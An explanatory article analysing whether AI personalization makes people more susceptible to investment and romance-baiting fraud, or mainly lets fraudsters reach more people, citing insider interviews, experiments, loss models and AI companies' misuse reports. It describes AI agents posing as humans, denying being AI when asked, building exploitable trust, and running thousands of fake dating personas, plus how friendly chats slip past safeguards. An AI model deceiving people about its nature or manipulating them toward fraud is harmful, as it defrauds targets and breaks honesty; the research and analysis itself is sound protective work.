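# Does AI personalization make people more susceptible to investment and romance fraud?

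## How these frauds work and where personalization enters

Investment fraudsters take money by offering investments that are fake or grossly misrepresented, and romance fraudsters do it by feigning a romantic or close personal relationship. Both frauds are older than the internet, but fraudsters now run them through social media, dating sites and messaging apps, and many write their messages with language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2025, people reported losing more than $8 billion to investment fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026).

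How much AI adds to these frauds is disputed. A model that adapts its words to one person might make that person more likely to pay, or to pay more. It might instead have little effect on any one person but let fraudsters try an old approach on many more people for less money. Total losses would rise either way, so distinguishing the two effects requires careful definitions and a clear picture of how a long fraud proceeds.

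Much of the evidence concerns a hybrid called romance baiting, in which a feigned relationship leads to a fake investment. Fraudsters call it pig butchering because they "fatten up" the target with affection first. INTERPOL (2024), the international police organization, has urged people to stop using that name because it is stigmatizing. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, Acharya and Holz (2024) gathered 2,570 victims' accounts from a public database of abuse reports, along with social media posts and news stories, and treat the scheme as an outgrowth of romance and investment scams. Official statistics capture the hybrid poorly because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so a romance-baiting case counts as either investment fraud or romance fraud. IC3's romance category also includes feigned friendships and family ties.

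### One case from the first message to the last fee

A long fraud has three stages: contact, when the fraudsters find a target; trust, when they build the relationship; and extraction, when they take the money. All three occurred in a case where the US government used civil forfeiture to recover money for the victims. According to the Justice Department, the victims received unsolicited messages that seemed to have been sent by accident. Once they answered, the fraudsters drew them into conversation and eventually persuaded them to move to an encrypted chat application.

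Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 fraud insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), from trafficked workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds to the managers above them. The operator, who conducts the conversation for the fraud organization, has to collect personal information in the first few chats. A Malaysian trafficking victim listed the required facts: name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team used this information to decide whether the person was worth pursuing before anyone used it to persuade them.

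The trust stage, which the Justice Department's account mentions only in a phrase, is slow and laborious. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on making contact and building trust. Operators write to the target daily for weeks or months and bring up money gradually. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an operation, apparently based in Cambodia, in which the fake persona would boast of large online gains and often credit the advice of a relative in finance.

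The next step is a fake trading platform. In the forfeiture case, the perpetrators encouraged victims to "invest" in cryptocurrency through a website that imitated a legitimate trading service. The site displayed sizeable gains while the deposits went to the perpetrators. Such sites are cheap, and one trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a replica sold for a little over $200.

Fraudsters often allow a small early withdrawal. The Justice Department, describing a separate group of cases, explained that the payout builds trust and helps convince victims that the platform is real. Some victims can withdraw both their original deposit and their supposed earnings, according to IC3's public guide *Investment Fraud*. But the victims who had answered the seemingly accidental messages never withdrew more than trivial amounts. When they tried to withdraw larger sums, the perpetrators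 told them they had to send more money to cover taxes and fees on their profits.

IC3 warns that victims often pay more in these invented fees to unlock their funds than they had deposited up to then. The FBI's June 2026 alert, *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams*, describes couriers who collect cash at victims' homes. The victim's fake balance then rises, and when the victim next tries to withdraw, the scammers demand another round of taxes and penalties.

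An organization can use much the same website and tax demand on anyone, but the conversation around them varies with the target. By 2025, organizations were using AI in that conversation, mainly in the contact and trust stages. Gressel and colleagues had no reports of AI running the whole trust stage on its own. Senior staff still handled extraction, because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

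### Four things that go by one name

Personalization, in the strict sense, means changing the words, the speaker or the timing based on information about the individual target. The phrase "AI-personalized fraud" is used more broadly, to cover fluent writing and translation, messages tailored from a profile, sustained conversations that remember the target, and synthetic voice or video. Complaint data do not separate these, because IC3 tags a complaint as AI-related whenever it contains any reference to AI.

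Translation may be the most ordinary of these uses. The operators OpenAI banned seem to have worked mainly in Chinese, and they used ChatGPT mostly to translate their chats into Japanese or English and the replies back into Chinese. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, reported using ChatGPT daily, with translation and polishing tone among its routine tasks. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies global security threats, examined a translation tool that covers more than 100 languages and is used in the compounds. A fluent message may well be more likely to get a reply than a garbled one. That would be an effect of AI but not of personalization, because every speaker of the language could get the same message.

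Fraudsters can likewise use synthetic voice and video without knowing anything about the target. On brief video calls, operators use face-swapping software to match the person in the profile picture, and they use the same face for every target. IC3 reports that fake investment clubs circulate AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives. By contrast, a call that uses a cloned voice of the target's grandson is highly personalized. A fraud that uses a deepfake therefore may or may not be personalized.

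Tailoring from a profile can be crude. According to OpenAI, the Cambodian operation targeted men who appeared to be over 40, often in medical professions, and frequently replied to posts about golf. This is close to microtargeting, which means choosing a message based on someone's demographic or psychological profile, without a conversation. Some organizations hold much more detailed records. *Scammers’ abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (McPherson and Kelly, 2026) describes papers that fraudsters left behind in a hurry, including a profile of a 73-year-old Japanese retiree with his phone number and bank balance. Such a file is weak evidence of tailored persuasion, because a bank balance would help even a fraudster who uses the same script on everyone to decide whom to spend time on.

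Varied messages are also easy to mistake for personalized ones. According to IC3, AI lets investment fraudsters produce "thousands of conversations that appear different to each prospective victim", but a model can vary its wording without any information about the recipient.

Personalization could go deepest in a sustained conversation, because the target supplies the information. Operators paste a target's messages into ChatGPT and get back a fitting reply. Software that C4ADS examined tracks targets across 15 communication platforms and lets one scammer pass a victim to another, so the record can carry over between operators. It is unclear how much remembering these details matters. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a chatbot posing as a person sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants readily accepted an excuse about being forgetful.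 This is an anecdote from a small study, but it is a reason not to assume that accurate recall produces the trust.

### Susceptibility and exposure

Susceptibility is the probability that a given person pays, and how much, once a given fraud attempt reaches them. Exposure is the number of fraud attempts that reach people. A simple identity connects both to the money lost:

losses = people contacted × share who reply × share of repliers who pay × average loss per payer

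If each person gets one attempt, exposure is the number of people contacted. Multiplying the other three factors gives the average loss per person contacted, a measure of susceptibility in dollars.

In an invented example, a fraud organization contacts 1,000,000 people and 1% of them reply, starting 10,000 conversations. Of those who reply, 2% pay an average of $5,000 each, so 200 people lose a total of $1 million. If the organization then adopts AI, two things might follow.

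| | People contacted | Share who reply | Share of repliers who pay | Payers | Total losses | Loss per person contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 200 | $1 million | $1 |
| Contacts double | 2,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 400 | $2 million | $1 |
| Paying share doubles | 1,000,000 | 1% | 4% | 400 | $2 million | $2 |

A fraud organization can double its victims and their total losses either by contacting twice as many people or by getting twice the share of them to pay. Only the second is a rise in susceptibility. An investigator who sees only the victims and their losses cannot tell which happened. Telling them apart requires the loss per person contacted, which cannot be calculated without knowing how many people the organization approached.

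One person using AI software can target a very large number of people. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and targeted some 50,000 in a single month, across at least 17 countries. These figures come from his own account and from records he smuggled out to the Associated Press, whose investigation ABC News published as *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). They show how many people he targeted, but not whether the software made any of them easier to defraud.

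A few very large losses can also distort the average loss per payer. The 58 American victims interviewed for Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), another part of the same investigation, each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million.

The paying share can also rise without anyone becoming more susceptible. Suppose that half of the 10,000 repliers in the example are lonely and well off and pay at a rate of 3%, while the other half pay at 1%, for an overall rate of 2%. If the operators learn to recognize the first half and drop the rest, the paying share among the people they still pursue rises to 3%, even though each person is as likely to pay as before. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that operators routinely screen targets this way, judging their wealth, loneliness and skepticism early on and abandoning the unpromising ones. A higher paying share therefore counts as a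 rise in susceptibility only if the people are the same, or at least comparable.

### Which comparison bears on the question

Uplift is the change in an outcome that personalization causes, compared with the same approach without it. To measure it, a researcher would randomly assign people to two groups and give the model information about the people in only one. The model, persona, pacing and request would be the same for both groups. If more people in that one group complied, or if they gave more, personalization would explain the difference.

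Most experiments cited in this debate test something other than personalization, often the difference between AI and a human. In one by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants chatted over WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, both of whom they believed to be people. One was a trained member of the university's staff, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models well behind those of late 2026. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human.

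This striking gap bears directly on whether a fraud organization could replace its operators with software, but it does not isolate the effect of personalization. Both the AI and the human partners could learn about the participant and adapt, and no condition withheld that information. The AI was also warmer by many accounts and more persistent in seeking conversation, and participants sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Any of these factors could have produced the result. The human partners, with six hours of training, were probably less skilled than real operators, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

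Comparing a personalized AI message with a generic one raises a different problem, because the two can differ in fluency as well as in content. Suppose a model writes to Japanese golfers about their favorite courses in flawless Japanese, while a control group gets a clumsy stock text. If the golfers reply more often, the new message works better than the old one, but it's unclear whether mentioning golf made a difference. A third group of golfers, who get an equally fluent message from the same model written without any knowledge of them, would show whether it did.

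A control without personalization is easy to create for a single message, since the researcher only has to leave out the target's profile. It is harder in a long conversation, because the target keeps volunteering facts and a partner who ignored them all would seem rude or broken. A researcher could let the model respond normally within a day and erase what it had learned overnight. But this would also make the model less coherent, and part of any difference in trust would come from its apparent forgetfulness.

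## The view that AI conversation makes people easier to defraud

Some researchers who study romance baiting expect people to trust language models more than human operators and so be more likely to pay, in addition to the money the models save fraudsters. A model can answer at any hour, use what the target has told it, match its tone to the target's mood and stay cheerful indefinitely, while a trafficked worker in a scam compound may be handling dozens of chats at once. Gressel and colleagues argue that scammers exploit the same "empathy, helpfulness, memory, and emotional engagement" that people like in these models.

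In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, Greenberg (2026) quotes Yisroel Mirsky, a computer scientist on that team, on how little effort it took to build an agent that could "outperform a human at building this exploitable emotional trust". Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now leads an anti-scam group, told Greenberg that "we should be in great fear" of the team's results. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) treats the results as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators".

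Those who hold this view often also expect AI to help fraud reach more people. Gressel's team argues in a follow-up article, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), that models are increasing both the scale and the quality of these scams. The criminologist Fangzhou Wang also thinks AI makes romance cons harder to spot and easier to scale, according to Feltman, Mwangi and Sugiura in *How scammers use AI to steal hearts and money*. The claim about quality, unlike the claim about scale, concerns susceptibility.

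This view is right only if people mistake the model for a human, feel that it understands them, trust it more for that reason, and let that trust guide what they do with their money. There is good evidence for the first two steps, some for the third, and hardly any for the last.

### Mistaking a model for a person

In a standard Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick out the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran such tests with nearly 500 people, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* summarizes the results. The conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a replication. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it what kind of person to play. Without a persona its share fell to 36%, and the older GPT-4o reached only about 21%.

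Needing a persona is hardly an obstacle for a fraud organization, which has to invent one anyway. Newer models may also need less help with the persona. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish, described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected Finnish to be harder for a model because it has seen less Finnish text and because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal language. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions and added only a limit on answer length. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

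When the judges relied on the language of the answers, they were wrong more often than right, often because they took slang as a sign of a human author. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a self, such as memories, emotions or tastes. With only 36 judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model, but probably not a strong one.

Judges in both experiments knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone who answers an apparent wrong-number text has no such warning, so a model should pass as human more easily in the contact stage of a fraud than in a Turing test. But the trust stage lasts for weeks, which gives the model many more chances to make a mistake that exposes it.

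A suspicious target can also ask whether they are talking to an AI, but the plain question most people would think of was still a poor test in mid-2026. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a person, then asked each one whether it was an AI, using five wordings 20 times each. None of the models admitted it. In July 2026, Greenberg reported the team's later results for newer models. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded an admission. When the questioner only asked whether it was an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case.

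### Empathy and closeness

People usually rate a model's reply to someone in distress as more empathetic than a human's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that Desmond Ong and colleagues pooled 19 such comparisons and estimated a gap of about half a standard deviation in the models' favor. It adds a similar result for GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The gap seems to be larger in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimates it at 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. However, the raters in those studies were proxies who read the text, not patients talking with their own doctors.

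The effect extends to how people say they feel. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading a model's reply than a human expert's (5.43 against 4.15), and better able to cope. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) cites an exception, an experiment in which people found human-written stories more empathetic than a model's, regardless of who they thought had written them.

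In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied both the real author and the stated one, using answers from ChatGPT and from physicians. Chatbot answers scored higher than physicians' answers under either label, and scored highest when participants believed a physician had written them. A fraudster who passes off a model's messages as a person's benefits from both the AI writing and the human label.

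Most of this research concerns single replies, and someone can find a message kind without growing attached to its author. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied something closer to a relationship. Their 492 participants, students at German universities, took turns answering a series of questions with an unseen partner, a procedure psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, a Google model that was already dated when the team used it in February 2024. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner on a nine-point scale.

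When participants believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real people (3.85). With small talk, they felt closer to the people (4.33) than to the AI (3.82), although that difference could be due to chance. Across both kinds of conversation combined, there was practically no difference. The result for personal questions is worrying because romance-baiting operators try to move the conversation from small talk to personal matters.

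But the experiment also counts against personalization as the explanation. The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so the AI produced more closeness in the personal conversations without tailoring its answers to what participants wrote. This is probably because PaLM 2's characters disclosed more about themselves. Their answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. A fraud organization could script the same openness for human operators.

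The same experiment was also meant to measure trust through a game in which participants could transfer real money to their partner in the hope of a return. Almost half (47.4%) transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the analysis. It therefore remains unknown whether the extra closeness would have made anyone more willing to hand over money.

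Feeling understood does not necessarily lead to trust, either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about 50 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and, for comparison, also kept a journal. After the chats, they thought AI was much more capable of understanding their emotions and needs, but they trusted chatbots about as much as they did after journaling (3.30 against 3.25). The participants knew they were rating AI chatbots. A fraud target who believes she is talking to a person might respond differently, and testing that would require deceiving participants.

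### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues ran such a test in early 2025. Their paper came out that December and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in August 2026. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Ten withdrew for lack of time or interest, which left 22 people from 12 countries, most with university degrees. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each.

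The human partner and the agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each had an invented persona of the opposite gender to the participant. Both followed a seven-day agenda drawn from fraud playbooks and victims' chats. The agenda moved from icebreakers to more personal subjects, but the conversations stayed platonic. Software around the model made its texting look human and restarted the conversation after long silences. The agent denied being an AI if a participant asked.

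At the end of the week, participants rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5, before learning that one of them was an AI. Greenberg reports average ratings of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. If there were really no difference in trust, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

The AI's lead was clearer on some of the questionnaires in the overall score than on others. It was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), which covers statements such as being able to confide in the partner and expecting them to listen. One participant called the AI "a very good listener". The AI also had a clear lead in felt connection (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliableness, which concerns whether the partner would keep promises and commitments, could more easily be chance (p = 0.076). A person deciding whether to hand over savings presumably needs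 some trust in the other party's reliableness too.

At the end, each partner recommended a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed the one the AI recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Gressel and colleagues describe the AI's rate as significantly higher, but they don't report a statistical test for this comparison or how many people installed both apps.

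That number matters because every participant had both partners. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, reveals nothing about which partner was more persuasive. The comparison depends on the people who installed only one. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to choose the AI's app as the human's, like a coin toss. An exact test asks how often coin tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the data. In the most favorable case, all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Six people then installed only the AI's app and nobody only the human's, and the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The other possibilities are less favorable:

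| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the overlap is complete. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both apps, and the p-value would be about 0.11. The overlap was probably somewhat larger, since some people agree to requests more readily than others. The installation result is therefore suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the trust ratings, even though people usually quote its figures of 46% and 18%.

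### Other explanations for the gap

The human and the AI also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve, work it had been mentioning since the fifth day. People may be more willing to try an app as a favor to a friend who worked on it than to try a game, whether a human or an AI is asking. The researchers told Greenberg that they used different apps because participants might have noticed identical requests and become suspicious. That justifies using two apps, but not always assigning the same one to the AI. If half of the participants had received the productivity request from the human and the puzzle request from the AI, the difference between the apps would have canceled out.

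Another limitation is that the human partners had only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these partners lacked a real operator's months of practice and the desperation of someone working under threat. A better-trained human might narrow the gap considerably. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a randomized experiment with 968 participants, people became better at communicating empathy by practicing with a model and getting its feedback. Compounds also often put several operators behind one persona, which makes it easier to match a model's availability.

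Participants had unusually good reasons to trust both partners. Each partner introduced themselves as part of the study team, and participants had agreed to talk to them every day. An app from a member of a university research team is also fairly likely to be safe. Nobody risked any money, and the experiment skipped the stage at which most targets of a real fraud would have ignored the message.

None of these problems eliminates the trust result, but the experiment did not isolate personalization, because both partners could adapt to the participant. The results of Kleinert and colleagues make it plausible that much of the AI's advantage would remain without tailoring.

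### Whether real targets would be more vulnerable

Gressel and colleagues concede most of these limits, but they think the danger may be greater outside the laboratory. Their participants were probably more comfortable with technology than the people syndicates usually target. They argue that an AI that can deceive people at a university may do even better with more vulnerable people. They answer the objection that a week is too short by arguing that in a real fraud, the AI would often only need to build enough trust for a senior operator to take over. Participants had to chat for 15 minutes a day, but many chose to chat for longer.

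The point about duration is reasonable. The argument about vulnerability is less convincing because it doesn't separate how many people an AI can deceive from how much better it does than a human. Lonely or inexperienced people might be easier for both to deceive, in which case fraudsters would gain nothing extra by switching to AI. Real targets also differ from the participants in more than their familiarity with technology. They get a text message from a stranger, without a university's assurance that the conversation is legitimate, and a request for their savings gives even trusting people a reason to stop and think.

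According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out unaided that they were talking to an AI. Some participants wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided that it was human, in one case after the agent denied it. When the researchers revealed after the experiment that one of the two partners was an AI, however, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been obvious, and compare it to the way fraud victims recognize the warning signs afterwards. Hindsight bias could explain why people overestimate how much they had noticed, but not why they were right, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained real clues that participants overlooked or excused. The deception therefore looks more fragile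 than the Turing tests suggest, at least with models from early 2025.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human participants and a newer model, or a longer trial. Newer models would probably be more fluent and coherent, but their developers have tried to stop them from taking part in fraud. Anthropic told Greenberg that the findings did not reflect its current safeguards and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of cases in simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the appeal to invest, while their agent only had to be friendly. A friendly chat contains little for a safeguard to detect.

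The most recent test, *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026), had AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment. The leading models' safety features blocked the scams, and very small models were not capable enough to run one on their own. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, were both capable enough and open to misuse. If that holds outside the simulation, fraudsters who want full automation may have to use a less capable model than the best available. Nobody has measured how much a person would come to trust such a model over a week.

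Other recent tests also had no human participants. Models played both buyer and seller in the marketplace scams of *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), and both scammer and target in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which calls for evaluation with humans and for longer conversations. Such experiments can show whether and how a model will attempt fraud, but they cannot measure people's susceptibility to it, because the victim is a model with no savings to lose.

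## The view that AI mainly lets fraudsters reach more people

AI could also raise fraud losses without making anyone easier to persuade. Much of the work in a long fraud is talking to people who never pay. If a language model reduces that work, fraudsters can pursue people they would once have dropped.

The economic case for this view grew out of *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). The paper cited an online collection of scam emails in which 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country. By then the story was so well known that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people searching for the country. The scammers could easily have claimed to be from somewhere else. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, concluded that the absurd story was helping them.

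### Why fraudsters might want fewer replies

Sending an email costs almost nothing, but someone has to correspond with each person who replies. A person who plays along for weeks and then backs out takes about as much work as a victim and brings in no money. An absurd opening email drives most of these people away before the scammer spends any time on them. Herley argues that a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but would be less profitable overall because of the extra labor.

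In his model, a person is "viable" if they will pay when a fraudster pursues them, which means carrying on the conversation after the first message. The expected profit is

profit per person contacted = d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Here d is the share of people who are viable, t is the share of viable people the fraudster pursues, and f is the share of non-viable people the fraudster pursues. G is the net gain from a viable person, and C is the cost of pursuing a non-viable one. The first term is the income from victims, and the second is the cost of wasted conversations. Ideally, a fraudster would pursue every viable person (t = 1) and nobody else (f = 0), but fraudsters can't see who is viable, so lowering f also lowers t. Sending an absurd email lowers f at little expense.

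If fraudsters cannot tell the people in a group apart at all, they have to pursue everyone in it or no one. Pursuing everyone means that t and f are both 1, so it pays if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C. This rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

If a victim brings in $2,000 and a failed conversation costs $50, the threshold is 50/2,050, or 2.4%, so more than one person in 41 has to be viable for the fraudster to profit. If AI cuts the cost of a failed conversation to $0.50, the threshold drops to 0.025%, or about one person in 4,000.

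In an invented example of how this could affect losses, three groups of people have replied to a first message, and the fraudsters know roughly how promising each group is.

| People who replied | Viable share | Viable people | Profit if a failure costs $50 | Profit if a failure costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | $0.53 million | $1.00 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | −$2.95 million | $1.95 million |
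| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | −$47.95 million | $1.50 million |

At $50, only the smallest group is worth pursuing, and 500 people lose a total of about $1 million. At $0.50, all three groups are worth pursuing, and 2,500 people lose a total of about $5 million. Losses grow fivefold even though no one has become more susceptible.

The figures in this example are easy to misread. The average loss among everyone who replied rises from about $0.90 to $4.50, which could suggest that people had become easier to defraud. The average among those the fraudsters pursued falls from $100 to $4.50, which could suggest the opposite. Both averages change only because the fraudsters pursue a different mix of people.

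Real fraudsters can usually tell promising targets from hopeless ones to some extent. Herley also models a fraudster who scores everyone and ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The fraudster starts with the highest scores and stops when further targets would cost more in wasted conversations than they would bring in. Suppose that one person in 40,000 is viable and a victim still brings in $2,000. If a failed conversation costs $50, the fraudster maximizes profit in this model by pursuing only about 0.19% of viable people, so the cost of labor protects almost everyone who would have paid. If it costs $0.50, the fraudster pursues more than a third of viable people.

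Cheaper conversations also help fraudsters survive a run of failures. In another of Herley's examples, a fraudster has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The money pays for 500 attempts, and there is a 60% chance that all of them fail. If an attempt cost $0.20, the same money would pay for 50,000 attempts and bring in about 50 victims. A small group without savings could therefore try a fraud that only a large organization could sustain before.

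Little data supports the model. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counts how often emails mention Nigeria but not how often those emails succeed. Beginners may send most of these emails because the format is easy and familiar, and most of the emails may fail. That would undermine his explanation of the absurd opening but not the threshold, which follows from the model's definitions and holds whenever failed conversations take the scammer time or money.

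Romance baiting does not fit the original puzzle, because a text that seems to have reached the wrong number is quite believable. The organizations screen people a little later, in the first few chats, and can afford to because each victim may lose much more. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to G. If a victim brings in $50,000, an organization can spend $1,250 on each failed conversation and the threshold is still 2.4%.

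### Language models as cheap labor

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), published a few months after ChatGPT's release, security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied Herley's reasoning to language models. They argued that fraudsters had enough replies but were limited by the labor of persuading the people who replied to send money. With a model doing that work, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of frauds at once, in any language. They thought this was the main risk, and that it was missed by computer science students' tests of whether ChatGPT could write better phishing emails.

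They also argued that chatbots' tendency to confidently make things up would hardly matter in fraud. It makes them poor sources of facts, but a fraudster has to improvise anyway, whatever the target says.

Gressel and colleagues used interviews to map one division in Myanmar, where roughly 260 staff worked on contact and trust. These staff followed detailed playbooks, and nearly all their output was text, so a language model could probably take over an unusually large share of their work. Other divisions may be organized differently.

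In their daily work, the insiders used ChatGPT mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. Of the 34 who discussed AI, less than 35% mentioned trials that went further. In some of these trials, a model generated many variations on the first greeting, and in others, one operator used it to answer several targets at once.

The insiders said price was the main obstacle to automating the whole trust stage. Trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models through an API, the paid interface that lets software send requests automatically. AI had therefore not yet replaced these organizations' workers, whose time makes up most of C, but it made each worker more productive and let them write to targets in languages they did not speak. An AI specialist who worked for one syndicate told the researchers in November 2024, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." The remark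 supports both the view that AI increases reach, because it saves time, and the view that it makes people easier to defraud, because the scripts are more convincing.

Besides paying coerced workers, syndicates bear the cost of housing and guarding them and of securing protection from local authorities. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure on the compounds to push syndicates toward automation, because software is much harder to raid than a compound.

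### What AI companies saw in 2025 and 2026

AI companies can see some of this activity because they can read what suspected fraudsters ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) reports that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI primarily as a "scaling and efficiency tool". Most had added it to their existing methods, and translation was an especially common use. In June, OpenAI (2025) described a network, probably based in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial tasks. The network made these offers in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate its chats.

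Other uses of AI replaced more of the scammers' work. One Cambodian operation staged whole WhatsApp group chats between an "investment expert" and several supposed investors discussing trading. The operators translated each conversation from Chinese in a single block, so one target could be in a chat with half a dozen enthusiastic but fictitious strangers. A scam center in Myanmar used the model for office work such as schedules and dormitory assignments, according to OpenAI.

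Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, described a Telegram bot that sold AI help to romance fraudsters and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered replies in several languages for different stages of the fraud, and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". The advertisement shows that fraudsters wanted emotionally intelligent replies, but not whether those replies earned them more than ordinary ones would have.

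By 2026, some groups were using models to run entire parts of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that lured Indonesian men with social media ads for a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist handled the first contact. A mix of automated messages and human operators took over on Telegram, and then a "mentor" who used ChatGPT pressed the target to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI estimates that the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify how much money they made.

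Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of automated conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. A person writing one message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day would write about 20,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed more than 100 people working at that pace to write them all. It also hired gig workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, mainly for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

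This case bears on whether trafficked workers are still cheaper than models. Dating app users probably spend far less than victims of romance baiting, so the studio could hardly have made money unless each conversation cost very little. Yet at least one organization evidently still wanted people to do the chatting, even though it had a model that could do much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. The network was using ChatGPT to write ads for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines.

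Fraud operations also combine human labor with AI. Koorimannil, the trafficked worker, used AI software to chat with more than 100 people on a typical shift. An organization that already holds workers against their will can cut the cost of each conversation by giving them such software, without paying for a system reliable enough to run unattended.

This evidence supports the claim that fraud groups adopted AI largely to save labor. It is much weaker evidence that AI leaves targets' susceptibility unchanged, because the companies see what operators request but usually not how targets respond. Some of the activity that OpenAI classes as scaling also involved personalization, since a reply that ChatGPT drafts from a target's messages saves time and is tailored to that person. The reports also don't cover groups that run open models on their own computers.

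### What could limit wider reach

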